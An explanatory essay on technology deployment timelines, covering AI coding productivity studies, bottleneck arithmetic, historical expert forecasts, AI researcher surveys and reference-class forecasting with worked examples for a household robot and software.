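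METR thinks these data are unreliable and probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. For example, if AI saves a developer 60% of the time on half of their work and nothing on the rest, the true saving is 30%, but the trial will find none if the developer submits only tasks where AI doesn't help. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers couldn't say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

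### More code, few more releases

Finishing a programming task faster doesn't necessarily get more software to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared how much each produced afterwards.

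| Measure of output | Output with AI tools as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers added up the tools' effects. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that they did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work without supervision, because those agents can't release software directly. Without these agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than 30%.

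People's use of new software grew even less. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four large marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of apps during their first three months didn't increase in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, and its evidence about quality is only indirect, so each release may contain more improvements than it used to.

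A simple formula explains why one slow step limits the benefit of a fast one. If coding takes a share p of the work on a product, and AI makes it s times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an estimate by the consultants Bain that writing and testing code takes up about 25–35% of the work of software development. If that share is 30%, doing this part twice as fast makes the whole job 1.18 times as fast. Doing it ten times as fast makes the whole job 1.37 times as fast, and doing it instantly would make it only 1.43 times as fast. For the radiologists who spent 36% of their time interpreting images, software that did all of the interpretation instantly would allow at most 1.56 times as much work.

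Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, is 0.25. In the simplest case, with a single stage and equal weights, this gives

output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1 and code rises to 2.8 while effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

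Faster engineering does not shorten the stages that come after it. If a medical device needs two years of engineering followed by eight years of trials, approval, purchasing and training, doing the engineering overnight would cut the total from ten years to eight. The engineers would see their own part shrink from two years to a day, and could easily expect the product far too soon.

### Can AI do the fitting-in itself?

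The formula assumes that the other steps stay slow. An AI system may be able to do some of them, such as reviewing code, writing training material, moving a hospital's records to a new format or preparing an application to a regulator, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. Demirer told Eastwood that AI tools can remove bottlenecks as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. There are already signs of this. The first AI coding tools, which suggested code as people typed, raised releases by about 10%, and the agents that came next raised them by another 20%. But much of the work of fitting a tool into a hospital depends on institutional knowledge, such as which nurse has time to take the photographs.

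AI can also reach people through tools they already have, as chatbots did through the web browser. Radiologists have long dictated their reports into software, and in April 2025 about 40 of them began using a new version that organises their findings and drafts the conclusion. By November 2026 more than 2,200 were using it, and it handled 75% of the daily reports at a very large group of practices, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* (2026). Mosaic sells the software, and a single group can change its software more easily than thousands of independent hospitals can. Even so, this is very fast adoption for medicine. In AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), 81% of American doctors reported using AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023.

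Mosaic's software could spread this fast partly because radiologists still review and sign every report, so nobody had to change the rules on liability or payment. Software that reads scans without a radiologist can't avoid those rules. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, has said AI could already replace a great many radiologists, a claim AuntMinnie's article disputes. If Katz is right, the remaining delay depends largely on legislators, regulators and insurers. They could change the rules within a year or keep them for decades, and knowing how the software works does little to help predict which.

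## Cases where insiders were right or expected too long a wait

People who build a technology sometimes get the date about right, or expect too long a wait. The best-known examples are anecdotes, and most look weaker when checked against the original sources. The evidence is better for energy technologies and AI, where researchers have compared whole sets of forecasts with what happened.

### Wilbur Wright and Ernest Rutherford

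In August 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright left North Carolina disappointed with a glider that produced far less lift than they had calculated. Wilbur later recalled predicting that people would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime, in an account quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*. In a 1908 speech in Paris, he said he had predicted 50 years, according to the collection Great Aviation Quotes. Orville remembered the prediction as a thousand years, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission prints both brothers' versions. They made their first powered flights in December 1903. If Wilbur did say 50 years, the actual wait was about a twentieth of that.

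All three versions come from memory, and a larger number makes a better story. Wilbur was almost certainly discouraged, though, and his reasoning was the first-step fallacy in reverse. He compared the time and money they had spent with the progress they had made, and judged from one bad season how far they still had to go. Much of the trouble came from errors in the published figures for air pressure on wings, which the brothers soon corrected with a small wind tunnel. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had watched some of the flights but was less close to the work than Wilbur, was rightly more hopeful and told the brothers that their results were the best anyone had achieved.

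Wilbur's prediction was also only about a first flight. Fifty years would have been a reasonable estimate of when people would routinely travel by air, since the first jet airliner entered service in 1952.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Nine years later a nuclear reactor was running in Chicago. But according to the report in *The Times*, quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011) on the physics blog Backreaction, Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, which he said was a very inefficient way to produce energy. He was right about this, because nearly all the protons lose their energy without hitting a nucleus. Reactors use neutrons instead. A short agency report in New Zealand, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science*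 (1933), didn't mention the protons and presented the remark as a judgment on atomic energy in general.

Rutherford named no date, so we can't score his prediction, and he may not have been giving his real opinion. Backreaction cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose, to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that people might release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's theory is hard to prove, but speakers can have reasons to make a technology sound distant.

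### Energy costs that fell faster than experts expected

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some of the forecasts came from expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of possible costs and how likely they are. The others came from simple models. One of these is Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer unrelated to the brothers, which links a product's cost to the total amount produced so far:

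cost = cost of the first unit × (total production)^(−b)

Each doubling of total production then cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20%, three doublings reduce the cost to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51% of what it was. In another kind of model, based on Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year.

A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the true cost nine times in ten, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. But both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from one of the institutes involved. The press release also reports the researchers' warning that six related technologies,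 over ten years at most, are too few to support a general rule.

Wind power experts have greatly underestimated how fast costs would fall. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) describes a 2015 survey in which experts gave, among other estimates, a cost they saw only a 10% chance of beating. By 2019 the actual cost was lower still. Electricity from onshore wind had become about a third cheaper in five years, with a learning rate of 35–46%, two to four times the long-term average. Extrapolating from the past would therefore have underestimated the fall too. In a repeat survey in 2020, experts' cost estimates for 2050 were about half those from 2015.

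Many of these experts had good reason to promote wind power, so desirability bias should have made their cost estimates too low, but something else evidently outweighed it. Berkeley Lab's suggestions include competitive auctions, low interest rates and the rapid growth of turbines. Governments and lenders were responsible for the first two. Experts who overlook what other people will do usually expect deployment too early, but here the people they overlooked sped things up.

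The organisers also checked which experts had been most accurate, which few studies of technology forecasts do. For offshore wind, the people they had identified beforehand as leading experts were more accurate than the rest. For onshore wind, people with broad knowledge of the technology or market were more accurate than specialists in components. Accuracy did not depend on the kind of organisation an expert worked for, whereas Tichy found that business experts were the most optimistic.

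Experts may also be better at describing a technology than at predicting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts did poorly when asked directly for future costs. In a 2024 study, experts instead rated how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed. The researchers derived learning rates from these ratings, and the resulting cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs.

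Even a cheap wind farm needs a permit and a connection to the grid, so a fall in cost does not guarantee deployment. Experts also do not always overestimate costs. American nuclear reactors became more expensive and took longer to build as companies built more of them.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. Alexander graded their median answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023, and the results at first look excellent. He found that the panel had expected six milestones too early and six too late, and that most of the errors were small. In 2022 Grace's team put the same questions to a new panel of 738, which did much worse.

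| Milestone | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | First achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
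| Beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

When Alexander checked the second panel's forecasts, nine milestones had already happened, all earlier than the panel expected. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey. The 2022 panel expected a program to beat champion poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, though the panel had expected them to take four to ten years.

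Alexander argues that people pick a wait that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, whatever the year. If researchers always say "six years" for a moderately hard task, and AI masters it in 2022, a panel surveyed in 2016 will be right and one surveyed in 2022 will be six years too late. The answers partly fit this explanation. If researchers had kept giving the same wait, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys, and the median milestone's date moved three. Some of the first panel's success was therefore probably luck.

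The score of six to six is also less clear-cut than it looks. By the dates in Alexander's table, up to eight milestones were late, some by only half a year or a year. Two that he counts as early successes for the 2016 panel appear as not yet achieved in his table for 2022. A check in 2023 also came too early to include the panel's worst errors, which were in mathematics. The panel expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051. Google's Gemini Deep Think won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest for school students, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). AI was also proving important new theorems 40 years earlier than the panel expected.

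Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, also doing the work better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the researchers thought each had a 50% chance of happening.

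| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines able to do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of every occupation possible | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Both questions in 2023 included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69-year gap between the answers doesn't measure how long AI needs to spread through the economy. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. People who got the second question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of difficulties. Another change of wording had a large effect. Researchers who named the year when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task gave a median wait of 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years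 implied 34.

The milestones were also about capability. Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. These surveys therefore don't show whether AI researchers expect everyday use too early. They do show that researchers can badly underestimate progress in their own field, if that field is taken to be AI as a whole. Someone who publishes on robot vision may know little about language models, and only 7.6% of participants had thought extensively about when AI would surpass humans.

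Skilled forecasters from outside the field have made similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions about several subjects. Overall, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding forecasting record. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more.

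In a later survey by the institute, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Before that survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon Naam puts at four hours.

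Forecasts of use are rarer. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. Revenue roughly measures use, since customers have to want a product enough to pay for it. Enthusiasm didn't seem to make forecasts much less accurate either, since in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

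### Deployments that came quickly

OpenAI's staff knew ChatGPT well and controlled its release, but they did not foresee how fast it would spread. They released it in November 2022 as a "research preview", and *The Atlantic* later reported that employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users after five days.

AI weather models also reached professional users quickly. The US National Hurricane Center has used them since June 2025, about two and a half years after Google DeepMind first described GraphCast, an early AI model for global forecasts. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that DeepMind's newer model predicts storms three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026)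 that the newer model's predictions of storms' paths had beaten the center's official forecasts that season up to early September, by as much as 30% at five days. The center's forecasters already compared many models before writing a forecast, so they could add another without changing how they worked.

Coding agents spread fastest inside the companies that make them. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. These changes came within two years of a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

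### Amodei's code and OpenAI's intern

In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. In October he said the 90% prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, but in January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told *Fortune* that the share across the company was 70–90%. Amodei was therefore roughly right about his own company, if perhaps a few months early, but wrong about programming in general. Google, which makes its own coding models, said in autumn 2025 that AI was generating about half its code.

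The share of code is also an easy target to reach without replacing much human work. If developers still typed as much as before, the 17.3-fold rise in lines of code that Demirer and colleagues estimated would put AI's share at

(17.3 − 1) ÷ 17.3 ≈ 94%

although software releases rose far less. Amodei could have been exactly right about the code and still have misled anyone who took the forecast to be about finished software.

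OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might fail completely at this goal. In September 2026 the company said it had succeeded. By its account, the ratio of actual to predicted time was about 1, much better than for most forecasts of self-driving cars. But OpenAI set the goal, defined "intern" without a numerical threshold and judged the result.

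The figures it published afterwards leave room for disagreement. In October its agents still failed at more than half of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Whether a manager would be pleased with an intern who did that well depends on the work. An outside judge could have settled the question with a list of tasks and a pass mark set in October 2025.

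Both forecasts were also partly plans. Amodei and Altman could tell their staff to use the agents, pay for the computing and have engineers fix any problems, without having to persuade a hospital or obtain a licence.

### What the fast cases have in common

New technologies may spread quickly when people can use them through devices and channels they already have, mistakes do little harm, users can check the results, and the builder also controls the deployment. An insider's forecast of the deployment date should then be more reliable, because fewer of the remaining steps depend on outsiders. This is only a hypothesis, since it is based on a few successes and several cases fit it poorly.

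| Case | Existing channel | Cheap errors | Users can check | Builder controls use | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents in AI laboratories | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Fast |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes | Release only | Fast |
| AI hurricane models | Yes | No | Within days | No | Fast |
| "Thinking" models in ChatGPT, first year | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes | Release only | Slow |
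| Amazon's drones | No | No | Yes | Partly | Slow |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Partly | No | No | No | Fast |

Only the coding agents have all four features. A bad hurricane forecast can kill people, but an experienced forecaster sees the model's output before the public does. The "thinking" models had the same advantages as ChatGPT itself, yet few ChatGPT users chose them in the first year they were available. Easy access evidently isn't enough if people don't know why they should use something.

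Covid-19 vaccines are the clearest exception, even though a mistake could have harmed millions of healthy people, nobody could check a dose for themselves, and the companies needed regulators' approval. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, whose government institute was helping to develop one of the Covid-19 vaccines, said a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. Britain authorised the first after nine months, and every American adult was eligible about four and a half months later. Fauci's range was too long for the first approval and about right for general availability.

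Governments had paid companies to manufacture doses before the trials were finished, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Stages that usually follow one another overlapped because almost everyone involved wanted the vaccine urgently. Insiders who know that a technology will get this kind of help can reasonably predict early deployment, though few technologies get it.

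## Estimating from how long comparable technologies took

Anyone who says that a technology will spread unusually fast needs to know how fast technologies usually spread. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster first finds out how long similar cases took, and only then considers what is special about the new one. Kahneman and Tversky outlined a version of this method in 1977, in the paper that named the planning fallacy, and the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later turned it into a procedure for large construction projects.

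### The steps

The forecaster first chooses a class of comparable technologies, using only features that people could have known at the start. The class could be household appliances with a working prototype, but not successful household appliances, because nobody knew at the prototype stage which ones would succeed. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples.

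Next, the forecaster collects the lead time of every comparable technology, measured between the same two points, and includes those that failed or are not yet deployed. The default estimate for the new technology is the middle of this distribution, and the spread gives the range. An insider who predicts a shorter lead time than any past case needs a very good reason.

The last step is to adjust for that reason, but only if it would have predicted speed in the past. Signed orders might qualify, if products that had them arrived sooner. A talented and confident team probably doesn't, since many late projects had one too. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a formula:

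adjusted estimate = class average + r × (insider's estimate − class average)

Here r measures how well insiders' estimates have distinguished fast cases from slow ones. The forecaster ignores the insider's date if r is 0 and adopts it if r is 1.

### The record in construction

In 2004 Flyvbjerg helped Britain's transport department work out how much to add to cost estimates. The record of past rail projects implied adding 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. Edinburgh's tram was the first test. Its planners expected to spend £320 million, including an allowance for risk, and the new method gave £400 million at 80% confidence. The tram opened in 2014, three years late and on an altered route, at a cost of £776 million, nearly twice the new estimate.

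Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) got better results in a broader test on 56 real projects, where the method forecast both cost and duration more accurately than the standard techniques they compared it with.

Critics such as Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui object that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the estimate politicians had when they decided to build. Projects often grow after that, so part of the overrun is the cost of a bigger project, and overruns measured from the signing of the contract are much smaller. Flyvbjerg replies that the early estimate persuaded people to go ahead. A manager who receives a larger budget may also spend all of it, which makes the forecast look accurate.

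Estimating from comparable projects is also harder for technologies than for railways, because builders eventually finish most of the railways they start, whereas many prototypes may never be deployed.

### Measured lead times

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, measured 13 technologies from invention to wide use. They date invention from the first laboratory test of a prototype, which is close to a demonstration. Wide use begins when the number of products in use reaches 20% of its peak, or of the latest figure if the number is still growing. Nine of the 13 are products that people use directly:

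| Product | Invention to market (years) | Market to wide use (years) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television (worldwide) | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Cash machine (UK) | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| LED bulb (UK) | 10 | 14 so far | 24 so far |
| Video recorder (UK) | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery (worldwide) | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Mobile phone (US) | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb (UK) | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| Cathode-ray television (US) | 26 | 18 | 44 |
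| Car (US) | 23 | 46 | 69 |

Four of the 13 technologies generate electricity. They took between 39 years (nuclear power in France) and 55 years (solar power in Germany), with a median of 43, compared with a median of 32 for all 13. Rogan's *How long does energy innovation take?* reports that engineering students at University College Cork guessed eight to ten years when asked how long a new way of generating electricity would need to reach 20% of its market.

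The estimate depends heavily on what level of use counts as deployment. Americans took to cars quickly in the early twentieth century, but the number of cars kept growing with population and incomes, so the country didn't reach 20% of its 2014 total until 1954. Even a much lower threshold can take a long time to reach. Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020) reports that the International Energy Agency expected several new clean technologies to take from 18 to more than 100 years to get from a first prototype to 1% of the market in the leading country.

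### Technologies that never arrive

Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures, so their median measures only how long the wait was for technologies that succeeded. Medicine is an example of how misleading such a figure can be for someone looking at a new prototype.

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, followed 367 therapies from their first published animal study. Among the 281 whose first study was at least ten years old, half had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. The approved therapies took a median of ten years. A researcher who tells a patient "about ten years" is therefore giving a figure that applies only to the one therapy in 20 that is approved. Since about half of those take longer, the chance that a new therapy is approved within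 ten years is roughly 2 or 3%.

They also tried to estimate the median wait for all therapies, using a method that keeps the unfinished cases. At each arrival, the method multiplies the share still waiting by

1 − (arrivals ÷ number still under observation)

A therapy first tested six years ago counts as waiting for six years, then drops out of the calculation as neither a success nor a failure. The median is the time at which the share still waiting falls to one half. For these therapies the share never fell that far, so there was no median. Even the 5% may be too high, because researchers are more likely to review fields in which something has worked.

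The result here also depends on what counts as arrival. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* classifies 83 drugs that went from studies of injured rodents to human trials. Only three were clear successes for that injury, but regulators had approved another 29 for some other use.

Samples that include only successful products also make adoption seem to be getting faster. A product invented in 2000 could appear in a 2018 study only if it had spread within 18 years, while one invented in 1900 had more than a century. Gross and colleagues found that recent products spread faster, but warned that their sample was too small to confirm a trend. Some of the difference may arise because recent products that spread slowly were left out.

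Surveys can also hide the failures. In MIT's *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Survey Results*, the median forecast for when AI would raise American workers' median income by 15% was 2030, but that figure apparently excludes the 71 of 140 participants who answered "later" or "never".

### A robot and a three-year estimate

Suppose an engineer has just shown a robot clearing a table and loading a dishwasher, and says that people will be able to buy the robot in three years. The nine consumer products above, a small reference class, took 5, 5, 7, 10, 12, 13, 19, 23 and 26 years to reach the market, so three years would be shorter than any of these times.

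With nine past cases and no other information, a tenth is equally likely to fall into any of ten gaps: before the fastest, between any two neighbours, or after the slowest. The chance of beating the fastest product's five years is therefore about 10%, and the chance of landing between 5 and 26 years is about 80%. These figures assume that the robot goes on sale at all. The class contains no failures, so the forecaster has to supply a share:

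| Share of prototypes that never go on sale | On sale within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Half | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| 95%, as with the therapies | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The 50% failure rate is a guess. It is somewhat higher than the 40% Seymour Fox gave for textbook teams and much lower than the rate in medicine. A better forecaster would search old trade-fair catalogues for household robots and count how many ever reached a shop.

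The engineer's own estimate deserves some weight. The class average is 13.3 years. If engineers' dates predicted differences between products as well as the thesis students' dates predicted theirs (a correlation of 0.77), the formula would give

13.3 + 0.77 × (3 − 13.3) ≈ 5.4 years

A product depends on many more people than a thesis does, so a lower figure seems more realistic. With r = 0.3, the estimate is about 10 years.

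The forecast would then be a 50% chance that the robot never goes on sale. If it does, the wait would be about 10 years, with a range of 5 to 26. The engineer's estimate of three years has less than a 5% chance of being right. Wide use is further off, since the fastest product in the class took 20 years from its invention to reach it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that the head of a humanoid robot company expects such robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030.

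### The same estimate for software

If the engineer had demonstrated a program, the class would be different. Here are five well-known pieces of software, with the time each took to become available to its intended users:

| Software | Wait (years) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.5 |
| AI hurricane models | 2.5 |
| Unix, commercial versions | 15 |
| Machine translation, for weather forecasts | 23 |
| MYCIN | Never |

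Two of the five arrived within three years, so by the same rule the engineer's date has a chance of about one in three, compared with less than one in 20 for the robot. But these are famous cases, not a random sample, and the choice of which technologies to count changes the estimate more than any later adjustment. Three years would seem normal to someone who counted only software from the past decade, but absurd if they counted only the older programs.

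The best way to choose a comparable technology is probably to look at the work that remains. A company could add a new skill to vacuum cleaners that people already own with an overnight update, so software would be the better comparison. A robot with new hands needs a factory, spare parts and someone to repair it, however good its software is, so other hardware would be a better comparison.

### Brooks's dated predictions

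If closeness to a project distorts estimates, experienced people who judge other people's projects should do better. Brooks had worked in AI and robotics for decades but was not close to the projects he was judging. He published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since.

After eight years, he judges that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic. He had expected electric cars to reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 they were still below 10%. He had hoped that by about 2025 a laboratory robot would be able to carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door, but he had seen none that could. By contrast, he lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that company executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by 2025, and by his count none came true.

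This comparison makes his record look better than it should, because most of his predictions are in the form "no earlier than" a certain year and can fail only if the event comes early. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have an almost perfect record but would have told us very little. His predictions are more informative when they give both ends of a range. He expected the next big thing in AI to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and large language models filled that role in 2023.

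His clearest miss, in the other direction, was predicting that driverless taxis would not pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service that looked like this in San Francisco eight years earlier. Brooks doesn't fully accept that it counts, because people help the cars remotely when they get stuck. Waymo told the *Los Angeles Times* columnist Michael Hiltzik that these helpers only choose between options and can't drive the car. Passengers' experience seems the better test for a forecast of everyday use, and by that test Brooks was much too cautious.

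Brooks also has a stake in this. He helps run a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which may make it easier for him to see the faults of robots with legs.

### A crowd forecasts cars

The forecasting company Good Judgment ran a public tournament on electric and self-driving vehicles from July 2017 to August 2018. Nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, all of which now have answers. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* that the crowd's average forecast favored the correct answer from the start on five questions, shifted to the correct answer during the tournament on ten, and still favored the wrong answer at the end on two.

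These outsiders were also too optimistic at first. They initially leaned towards faster progress on six of the eight questions about self-driving cars. They gave General Motors a 70% chance of testing a self-driving car in New York City by April 2018, but it didn't. Tesla had said it would deliver 100,000 to 200,000 Model 3 cars in the second half of 2017 alone. Most forecasters discounted that promise and at first expected between 50,000 and 200,000 by July 2018, but the true figure was about 28,400. They did better on battery costs, where they extended the previous trend and correctly expected a fall of 10–20%.

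The crowd was right about one question as most people would understand it, although the official scoring makes its forecast look too pessimistic. It gave Waymo a 15% chance of opening a driverless service to the public by July 2018. The organisers scored the answer as "yes" in March because the rules counted rides for a selected group of volunteers, but Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020.

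The tournament had no separate group of insiders, so we can't use it to compare their forecasts with those of outsiders. Its results do suggest that people who are misled by a company's optimism can correct their forecasts if they revise them every few weeks, an advantage that someone who names a date once on television doesn't have.

### Experts and trained forecasters on AI

A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, compares groups by asking AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions in monthly surveys planned to run for three years. The experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

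Some of the questions are about adoption. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) compares what experts and the public expected for 2030, including the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide and the share of working hours in which people will use AI. These questions specify a scale of adoption and a year, but their answers will not be known for several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports few differences between experts and superforecasters in the early results.

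In spring 2026, the three groups also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For AGI, defined in the survey as a product on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, superforecasters expected 2047 and experts 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts on both questions, though they should have given later ones if distance from the technology alone made people cautious.

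Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, from a lower starting point. They may have been slow to notice how fast AI was improving because they were further from the field, and their practice in forecasting may have helped them catch up.

### Mixed panels and separate questions

Since neither group is reliably better, Tichy's advice to mix specialists with informed outsiders still seems sound. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) gives similar advice, and calls it a common mistake to ask only older, well-established experts. It also warns against pushing a varied group towards consensus, because that would lose the variety. It focuses on the risk that forecasters will overlook a technology altogether, so it offers little evidence that mixed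 panels get dates right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that questioning the same experts repeatedly may show which of them respond best to new evidence.

A panel's varied expertise is more useful when each stage has its own question. For the kitchen robot, engineers could estimate when it will clear 99 tables out of 100 in homes that someone else picked. Safety inspectors could estimate when they would certify it, and retailers when they could sell and repair it at a price families would pay. Separate estimates are needed because the stages can take very different lengths of time. The compact fluorescent bulb, for example, reached the market in 5 years but took another 27 to come into wide use.

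Asking about each stage separately also helps the panel estimate the chance that the robot will never be deployed. If the panel thinks the robot has an 80% chance of passing each of three stages, given that it passed the one before, its chance of passing all three is only about 51%.

### When nothing seems comparable

The main objection to using reference classes for AI is that there may be no fair one. Past lead times come from technologies that people developed and deployed without such help, whereas an AI system might help deploy itself and build a better successor while customers are still learning to use it. Forecasters can also pick whichever class suits them, since AI resembles electricity in some ways and a phone app in others.

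One reply is that nearly every new technology looks unique to its builders, as Kahneman and Tversky observed of new products. That doesn't mean none is exceptional. Historians of energy have a similar dispute, and Gross and colleagues cite both sides. Sovacool lists rapid changes such as nuclear power in France and better cooking stoves in rural China. Grubler and others answer that the technologies in the fast cases mostly replaced something similar, had already been in use elsewhere, or offered buyers an obvious benefit. This answer allows for exceptions and gives features that a forecaster can look for in advance.

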